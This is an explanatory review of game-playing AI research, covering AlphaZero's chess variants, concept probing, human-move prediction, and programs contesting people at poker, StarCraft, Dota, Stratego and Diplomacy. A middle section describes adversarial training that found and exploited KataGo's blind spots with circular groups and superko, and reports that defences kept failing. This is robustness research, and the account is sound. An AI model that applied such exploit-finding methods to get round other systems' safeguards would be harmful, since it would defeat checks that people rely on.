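Professional chess has many draws, and players often follow prepared moves far into the game. Changing a rule might help, but testing a change used to require many people to play the new game for years. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, each with one main rule change. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, judged the quality of the play. For each variant, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

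They measured the advantage of moving first by White's expected score:

e = P(White wins) + ½ × P(draw)

A score of 50 percent means that neither side has an advantage. In ordinary chess at one minute per move, White scored 50.8 percent, winning 1.6 more games than Black in every hundred. The last column of this table uses the spread of the network's move probabilities to estimate how many different openings of ten moves per side are worth considering.

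| Rules | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Plausible openings, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 1.0 |
| Torpedo (pawns may always move two squares) | 56.8% | 54.0% | 1.3 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 4.0 |
| Pawns may move backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% | 107 |
| Pawns move only one square | 51.6% | 50.3% | 82,400 |

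The variants with the fewest draws were torpedo, a milder version of torpedo, no-castling and stalemate-as-a-win. These four also gave White the largest advantage, so a rule that reduces draws may also make chess less fair. In every variant, draws became more frequent with more thinking time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that perfect play may lead to a draw in all of them, as most people believe it does in ordinary chess.

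AlphaZero played one of the new pawn moves in 94 percent of its Torpedo chess games. When it was allowed to capture its own pieces, it did so in about half the games, usually to get rid of a pawn. The rule changes also affected which openings were playable. The Chigorin Defence, which is slightly inferior in ordinary chess, appeared to lose when pawns could move sideways.

All these figures describe AlphaZero playing itself. Tomašev and colleagues could not check whether it was equally strong in every variant, because there were no other expert players to compare it with. They also assumed, without testing, that positions hard for AlphaZero to calculate would be hard for people.

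People began playing no-castling chess partly because of an experiment with an engine. Kramnik promoted the variant publicly, and on 19 December 2019 Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first no-castling match between grandmasters, in London. The first tournament followed in Chennai in January 2020, and 89 percent of its games had a winner. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same players draw under ordinary rules, since a wide range of ability also produces decisive games.

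### Looking for human concepts inside the network

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it might have judged positions in terms no person would recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used a method called probing to test whether it did.

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. A probe tries to recover a human concept from that list. For example, the concept of the bishop pair equals 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 if not. The probe is a weighted sum:

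g(s) = w · z(s) + b

Here z(s) is the list of numbers for position s at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. They left AlphaZero's own network unchanged. If the probe predicts the concept correctly in positions that were not used to fit it, that layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

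They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. The concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 others that they programmed. As controls, they ran the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. The controls usually scored poorly, so most of the probes' success on the trained network came from what AlphaZero had learned.

Many concepts became easy to recover after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and usually within the first 10 of the network's 20 blocks of layers. To see which concepts affected AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value output from the difference in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Kramnik,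 who compared versions from different stages before he saw these results, described a similar order.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept. Probes could recover Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer, and the measure had almost no weight in the evaluation. Probing can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the later layers without human labels remained unexplained.

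AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, whereas the range in human games widened over time. AlphaZero started with almost equal probabilities for White's 20 possible first moves and ended with a spread equivalent to about 7 equally likely moves. In human games, the equivalent number grew from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent. Many players consider the Berlin and its main rival equally good, so an engine's strong preference for one of them may be a chance result of its training rather than a reason for players to copy it.

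Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may discard these concepts or represent them in a form that is harder to detect.

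Monroe and colleagues started from the network instead of a list of concepts. They trained a second model to break the activity of a chess network into 8,192 features, then looked at the positions that most strongly activated a sample of those features. Many of the sampled features matched known tactics, such as forks and pins. Because their network handles each square separately, they could also see where on the board a feature was active, which clarified some puzzling features.

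This research describes engines and can show that a network trained without human games represents piece values and king safety, but players already knew about both concepts.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the same approach could find knowledge that people lack. Several of them then worked on *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), which was released as a preprint in 2023 and published in PNAS in 2025.

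They started from AlphaZero's search, which prefers some lines of play to others. If an idea explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Schut and colleagues represented an idea as a list of weights v over the numbers in one layer, and searched for the list with the smallest total size that met this condition at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ stands for the layer's numbers along the preferred line of play, and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Setting v to all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also has to require a minimum difference. Keeping v small leaves most of its weights at zero and removes irrelevant information.

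This produces a large number of candidates, many of them familiar or useless. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

1. **Late learning.** They looked for ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Such ideas probably appear late in training.
2. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Useful ideas had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
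3. **Novelty.** They checked whether v was easier to reconstruct from the network's representations of AlphaZero's games than from those of human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed the last two filters. "Novel" here means that an idea is poorly represented in recorded human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

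The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores are anonymous, and a correct answer is AlphaZero's choice:

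| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25 percent before the lessons to 47 percent afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because of the weakness the pawn move created. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

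Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with three concepts unchanged and two getting worse, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than its likely error, but by a much smaller margin than under the published standard error.

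A more serious problem is that the study of grandmasters had no control group. When the pupil was a neural network, the researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players of this level are less susceptible to it. They call the result a proof of concept.

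In one experiment, four elite chess players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples from the engine. The experiment comes closest to the goal of using engines for analysis, because it was designed to teach people something an engine had learned. It did not test whether the players remembered the ideas or used them in tournaments.

### Predicting the moves people make

An engine's best move may depend on tactics that a weak player would never see. Developers have long offered easier opponents by limiting how far an engine looks ahead, but players often complain that this does not make the engine play more like a human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this complaint on games from Lichess by measuring how often an engine chose the move a person had played.

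They also built their own engine, Maia, by training AlphaZero's kind of network on human games instead of self-play. There were nine versions, each trained on 12 million games by players within a narrow range of ratings. Maia plays the network's most likely move without any search. The table gives the rating group that each engine predicted best, among players rated from 1100 to 1900:

| Engine | Group predicted best | Accuracy |
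|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 move ahead | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 players | 1900 | 52.9% |

The strongest Stockfish predicted the moves of almost every group of players better than its weakened versions did, even though it played far better than any of them. Limiting its search made it play worse without making its mistakes more like those of humans. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

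No program can predict every move, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Predictions have still improved steadily since 2020. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model for all levels, to make predictions more consistent across levels. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia predicted 51.6 percent of moves, Maia-2 52.0 percent, and Allie, a larger model from another group, 55.9 percent. Their own Maia-3 reached 57.1 percent with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

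Part of the improvement comes from using information beyond the current position. People follow plans, so their earlier moves help to predict the next one, even though a chess player in principle needs to know almost nothing about how a position arose. Maia-3 therefore receives the previous seven positions. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock.

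Search can help predict the best players' moves, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a short search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) kept Maia-3's predictions and used Stockfish's analysis to adjust them, which raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent for players rated above 3000 in fast games on Lichess. Very strong players calculate more accurately, so an engine's calculations are a better guide to their moves than to those of weaker players. Unlike the earlier method, Carlson's model also learns how much weight to give the search.

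Maia gave club players an opponent that makes typical human mistakes, which is more useful to practise against than a weakened engine. KataGo's human-style network brought the same idea to Go four years later. Maia's accuracy figures measure only how well it predicts human moves, so they don't establish whether players who practise with it improve faster.

### A team of different engines

Self-play normally produces one style of play, and a single style can have gaps. Zahavy and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero that contains a team of players in one network. An extra input selects the player. One member of the team tries only to win, while the others also receive a reward for reaching positions unlike those of their most similar teammate:

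reward = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) × (φ · (ψ₁ − ψ₂))

Here φ describes where the pieces stand in the current position, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the average placements for the player and for that teammate, and d is the distance between these averages. If d is smaller than the target ℓ, the player is rewarded for making its placements less like its teammate's. If d is larger, the reward changes sign and favors more similar placements. Without this limit, the reward for being different would encourage bad chess.

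The players came to prefer different openings, pawn structures and sides for castling. The best one was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, and choosing among the players according to the opening increased the lead to 50 points. As a team, the players also solved more of the puzzles that are hard for computers, including some that people can solve. The highest puzzle scores treat a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer, so they show what the team can suggest, not what it would choose by itself.

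A player might learn more from several good plans than from one. But Zahavy and colleagues tested only engines, so their evidence is about making AlphaZero stronger and more versatile.

### Solving games

Solving a game requires a proof, which a strong engine cannot provide by itself. A weak solution proves the result of perfect play from the starting position and supplies a strategy that achieves it. Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

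In 2023 the Japanese researcher Hiroki Takizawa announced that Othello on the standard 8 by 8 board is a draw with perfect play. Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, too many to examine. But proving a draw only requires showing that each side can avoid losing whatever the opponent does, so once the program finds one reply that avoids a loss, it can ignore the alternatives. Takizawa used a strong Othello engine to predict which replies would work, which greatly reduced the search. He then confirmed those replies by exact search, so the proof does not rely on the engine's predictions.

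Go is much further from a solution. In 2009 Erik van der Werf and Mark Winands extended exact results from the 5 by 5 board to rectangular boards with up to 30 points. KataGo's developers have since published opening books for 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 boards. Players can use them to study openings in great depth, but the books rely on the engine's evaluations, and proving them correct would require an exact search.

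## Where superhuman engines misjudge positions

An engine can change its evaluation of a position when given more computation. In an interview for the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu said that KataGo's ordinary networks were not good enough to build the 9 by 9 opening book because they kept finding refutations of their own play. He spent a few months training a network on 9 by 9 positions alone. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), which announced a version of the book about 70 percent larger, reports that some evaluations still swung widely, though most of the lines considered draws stayed the same.

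More computation can correct errors of this kind, but others persist even with far more search than any player would use. Researchers found the most serious one by training a program to look for it.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in November 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was not to imitate KataGo. Its search also used KataGo's network, instead of its own, to choose the opponent's replies. In ordinary self-play, the search chooses those replies with the program's own network, so it cannot plan to exploit a mistake that only KataGo makes. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to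 its weights.

An untrained program loses nearly every game to KataGo, so the adversary first trained against early, weaker versions. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it faced a stronger version, and later one with more search.

The first attack depended on the scoring rules. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a rule set for computer Go, players do not remove dead stones (those that cannot avoid capture) at the end, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stone. The adversary secured one corner and scattered dead stones over the rest of the board. Playing without search, KataGo estimated that it was about 135 points ahead on average, and passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and won by about 86 points.

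"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attack that gets KataGo to pass while its opponent's dead stones are still on the board. The computer rules used for scoring treat those stones as alive, so KataGo loses. The attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo used 32 search visits per move. People scoring a game normally agree to remove dead stones, so the attack has little bearing on whether KataGo's analysis is sound.

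Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched version, and a different attack emerged. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
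| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, the adversary's true win rate against KataGo could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent, because the sample was only 50 games. Even the low end is remarkable for a player that ranked around 17 kyu on KGS, the level of a novice, and lost to an author who was new to Go.

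A 97.3 percent score against KataGo would normally imply a lead of about 620 Elo points. But Elo ratings assume that strength against one opponent carries over to others, which is not the case here.

### Circular groups

The second attack exploits circular groups, which are groups of stones that close into a loop around enemy stones. It has three stages:

1. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring.
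2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
3. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game. KataGo often has time to save it, for example by capturing some of the stones around it, but its estimated win rate typically stays above 99 percent, often until one move before the ring is captured. AlphaGo's value network had similarly overestimated its chances of winning for eight moves in the fourth game against Lee.

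Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. His wins show that the attack does not require one exact sequence of moves.

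### Why KataGo misjudges them

Wu's hypothesis is that the network may count the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. Its layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points, so information about a liberty can travel all the way round the ring and may be counted again when it returns. Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones attacking it have eight. The attacker will win the race to capture, but a network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets twelve and predicts that the ring will survive.

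Wang and colleagues looked for the problem inside the network by comparing positions that differed by a single stone that broke the loop. A few channels in layer 26 reacted strongly to the difference, and KataGo's later corrective training changed the same channels. This suggests where the error shows up but does not confirm the double counting.

In the podcast interview, Wu describes another useful rule that fails when a group forms a loop. An eye away from the edge is usually false, meaning that it will not keep a group alive, if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it, because the opponent can then cut off the stones around the eye. In a loop, those stones may still be connected the long way round, so a group with two apparently false eyes can live. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. The usual rule would make this living group look dead, which is the opposite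 of the error the adversary exploits.

Self-play does not correct either mistake because circular groups seldom occur in KataGo's games against itself, according to a KataGo developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to fix the problem. Rings vary in size, eyes, liberties and the state of the group inside. The network does not seem to transfer enough of what it learns from ordinary capturing races to handle this variety, whereas a person can usually grasp the idea from a few examples.

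### Attempts at repair

KataGo began corrective training in December 2022. Wu picked positions from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

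Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More example positions.** They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much corrective training as the May 2023 network.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** For nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo.
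- **A different kind of network.** They built a program around a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's mostly local layers were to blame. With 32,768 visits per move it played at roughly the level of the best humans.

The original adversary won few or no games against any of these. New or retrained attackers did much better:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
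|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Circular | 65,536 | 27% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Circular, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
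| Nine rounds | Circular, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave some protection, since the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. But each defended network still had trouble with some variant of the circular attack, even though the variants differed in ways that hardly matter to a person, such as the size of the ring or of the group inside it. The transformer also lost, which suggests that local layers alone don't cause the error. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

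The gift attack exploits a separate weakness. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of the superko rule. The same shape is harmless in most games, so training does little to teach the network the exception. The error lies only two or three moves ahead, and search corrects it more easily than errors about circular groups. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search, but that the attack requires more precision against a deeper search.

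Learning to resist a known attack takes relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Training KataGo on a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make it safe, but nobody has shown how large the collection would have to be.

Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report progress with a network that alternates local layers and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a circular pattern and played each one 30 times against the original adversary. The mixed network lost 23.9 percent of the games, and a network with only local layers lost 70.4 percent. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every defence Tseng's team tested had looked good until someone trained a new attacker against it.

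Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, work on particular blind spots continued through 2025. No one seems to have published a test of the July 2026 transformer networks against a newly trained circular attack.

### Errors that arise without an attacker

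Engines have long had trouble with ladders. Each move in a ladder is nearly forced, but the outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. Programs without special handling for ladders still misread them, even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo avoids most of these mistakes because a conventional algorithm works out the ladders and gives the network the results.

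Ju and colleagues tested how much two networks had learned about ladders without this help. They trained a probe on each network to predict whether the stones would escape. The probe was right 59 percent of the time for the network with local layers and 80 percent for the one with the mixed design. They counted uncertain answers as wrong, so comparing 59 percent with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss understates how well the first probe did.

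Some opening sequences also needed special training. The Flying Dagger joseki, associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, contains unusual moves that a player must find to avoid a disadvantage. KataGo's training now includes many of its variations, but other engines still play some of them badly.

Endgames allow a stricter test because an exact solver can sometimes establish the right answer. Husna and Müller gave KataGo 22 composed puzzles in which White can win by half a point. With 100 visits, a strong network found a winning move about 74 percent of the time. Its success rate rose with more search and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, it never estimated the only winning move's win rate as high as 40 percent, and a longer search spent almost all its visits on a losing move.

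KataGo did better in matches against the solver, keeping the win in 90.8 percent of games from one set of endgames and in all games from an easier set. These puzzles depend on tiny differences between moves, so similar mistakes would rarely decide an ordinary game. Still, the mistakes show that searching longer does not always give a better result.

The hardest known test is problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. One side has more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture in a single move, but capturing them at the wrong time loses a larger race. Ordinary engines misjudge the position badly because such a group rarely occurs in normal games.

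In 2019 Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 GPUs. He writes in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that about 70 percent of the training games began from the problem or variations of it. Some of these variations came from human analysis, but KataGo was not given the human evaluations of them. It rediscovered most of the surprising moves people had found, one of them only in the last few days, and suggested three new ones. The best human line had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo had White winning by 1 or 2. Some of its estimates were still far off until Wu played the lines out.

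Volunteers continued the work. The website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 reports that by February 2022, after 11 more months of training, KataGo had settled on a 205-move line that White wins by one point. The line had not changed in the last seven of those months, despite efforts to make KataGo explore alternatives. The site calls the problem "potentially" solved and acknowledges that everyone may have missed a crucial move.

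Chess engines can similarly misjudge fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. In a puzzle that the Penrose Institute published in 2017, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. The pawns lock in the queen and rooks, and the bishops all move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Engines of the time rated Black as winning because Black still had the extra pieces wherever their search stopped. A draw by the fifty-move rule, which applies after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, was too many moves away for their search to reach.

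### How far to trust a verdict

The strongest argument for relying on engines is that their known failures are rare in the games people play. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with circular groups before their attack. They also found that more search helps KataGo avoid these mistakes. In ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win using 1,600 visits, it chose a correct move in eight when given 500,000.

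A person reviewing a game can also play out the moves and see whether the evaluation holds. KataGo's evaluation usually reflects the loss of a ring just before the capture, so this can expose the error if the person thinks to try the right moves.

An engine's estimated win rate can be 99 percent both when its lead is safe and when a ring of its stones is about to be captured. Longer searches do not always correct the error. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

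Checking one engine's judgement against another's is less reliable than it seems, because engines that learn in similar ways may share the same mistakes. The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two engines that even the best human players almost never beat. People have also used circular groups to defeat several other programs. Shared mistakes can also affect research that uses one engine to judge others. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that using KataGo as the standard may favour engines of similar design over human players.

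For everyday review, the argument that engines rarely misjudge positions is the better one, since an engine's preference between two ordinary openings is far more likely to be right than a person's. The argument is much weaker when someone is already studying a ring of stones, a huge capturing race or a composed problem, because these are among the rare cases. In such positions, a player should work through the critical captures on the board, however strongly the engine's evaluation favors one side.

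The strongest engine in matches is not always the best for analysis. The KataGo project offers a small network that a contributor apparently optimised to beat other superhuman programs. According to the download page, this network may be unsuitable for reviewing games because it can play badly when behind or in unfamiliar positions.

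## Contests between people and programs after 2017

After AlphaGo, researchers, including some at DeepMind, kept building programs to beat people. Between 2017 and 2022, their programs reached expert level or better in poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2, Stratego and Diplomacy. The claim that research shifted to analysis is therefore wrong for games research as a whole. It is more plausible for games that programs had already won, but even in Go, contests with people continued in a different form.

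### Poker and hidden cards

Both players in Go see the whole board, but a poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards, so the right action with one hand depends on what the player would do with all the others. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets another 100 in the last round. The opponent pays 100 for a chance to win 200. If more than a third of such bets are bluffs, the opponent gains by always calling. If fewer than a third are, the opponent gains by always folding. To be unexploitable, the player must bluff in exactly a third of these bets. AlphaGo's search looks for the best move in a single known position, so it cannot find this kind of balance.

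Poker programs find a strategy with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, for each action in each situation, keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much more it would have earned by taking that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, the program next raises 75 percent of the time, calls 25 percent and never folds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

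Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used this method in Libratus, which played four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Libratus won by an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands across 120,000 hands, for a total of almost $1.8 million in play money. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the human and the program swapping sides.

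The main objection was that the professionals faced a slightly different opponent each day, whereas AlphaGo had stayed the same throughout its match with Lee. After each day's play, Libratus computed better responses to the bet sizes with which the professionals had found weaknesses. But the professionals also compared notes in the evenings, and studying an opponent between sessions is normal in poker.

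Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose in the long run, so Brown and Sandholm had less theory to rely on. Pluribus took one seat against five professionals for 10,000 hands and won 4.8 big blinds per 100, with a standard error of 2.5. The profit was just under two standard errors, which is much weaker evidence than Libratus's result provided. Every player also started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas in ordinary cash games the stacks grow and shrink.

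Poker also does not fit well with the idea that players start using programs for analysis after programs beat them. Before Libratus played, professionals were already studying with commercial programs called solvers, which calculate near-equilibrium strategies.

### Video games and reaction speed

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden from them. They act continuously instead of taking turns, and DeepMind counted about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Strategies also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest self may lose the ability to beat older strategies. DeepMind trained its program, AlphaStar, in a league that included opponents trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs.

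In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either player, and DeepMind cited this as evidence that it had won by strategy. Players replied that in battle AlphaStar far exceeded its average, with short bursts of more than 1,000 precise actions per minute that no human could match. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. Komincz beat a version that had to use the camera.

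DeepMind then placed tighter limits on AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. The version described in October 2019 had to use the game's camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. The result was fairer but more modest, since the remaining 0.2 percent included the professionals whom the earlier, faster version had seemed to surpass.

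OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. A game involves around 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 in Go, and a program has to work out which of them contributed to the result. OpenAI Five lost two matches to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played the public online and won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games.

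Both sides in these games chose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and some items and abilities were banned. Much of the skill in professional Dota lies in picking a combination of characters that the other team cannot handle, so the restriction removed part of the game. OpenAI set the program's reaction time at about a fifth of a second, close to a person's. But the program read exact positions and health values directly from the game's data, while people had to find them on a screen.

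Fairness had been a minor issue in Go because the players take turns and Aja Huang could place AlphaGo's stones by hand. In a real-time game, developers have to decide how much of a program's physical advantage to remove for its wins to count as evidence of better judgement.

### Stratego and Diplomacy

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. The two players' pieces can start in about 10⁶⁶ possible arrangements, compared with about a million combinations of private cards in two-player hold'em. Poker programs reason about those card combinations one by one, but Stratego has far too many arrangements for that.

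DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used no search. Its training added a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, which kept it from cycling through the same strategies. Once training settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and the process repeated. In 2022 DeepNash won 84 percent of 50 games against expert players on the website Gravon, but it played whoever was online rather than a match against the best player. When Samuel Sokota and colleagues announced a stronger Stratego program in November 2025, they wrote that earlier efforts had not reached the level of top humans. They trained theirs to a far superhuman level for a few thousand dollars. Nine years after the Lee match, beating people was still a research aim in Stratego because it was still an open problem there.

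Diplomacy also requires conversation, since its seven players negotiate in private before all moving at once, and nobody can win without help from others. A program trained only by playing against itself might learn to negotiate in ways that make no sense to people. Meta's Cicero combined a language model, trained on messages from human games, with a planner that predicted what each player would do. In 40 online games with 82 people in 2022, it averaged 25.8 percent of the points, compared with the 14.3 percent that an equal split among seven players would give.

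The other players did not know that one of them was a program, and five-minute turns left little time for the long negotiations in which they might have found out. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero's advantage came more from tactics than from persuasion. Cicero was still built to win, but unlike the developers of the other programs, its developers had to model what people would say and do so that it could cooperate with them.

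### Language models playing each other

Since 2025, researchers have also used games to compare general-purpose language models. In August that year, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, launched the Kaggle Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight models. The models received the position as text, could not consult a chess engine, and forfeited the game after four illegal attempts at a move. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Some early games ended by forfeit within a few moves because models attempted illegal moves, which chess engines do not do.

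In February 2026 the organisers added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies by talking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led the chess rankings. The ratings come from games between the models, so they don't measure how well a model would play against a person.

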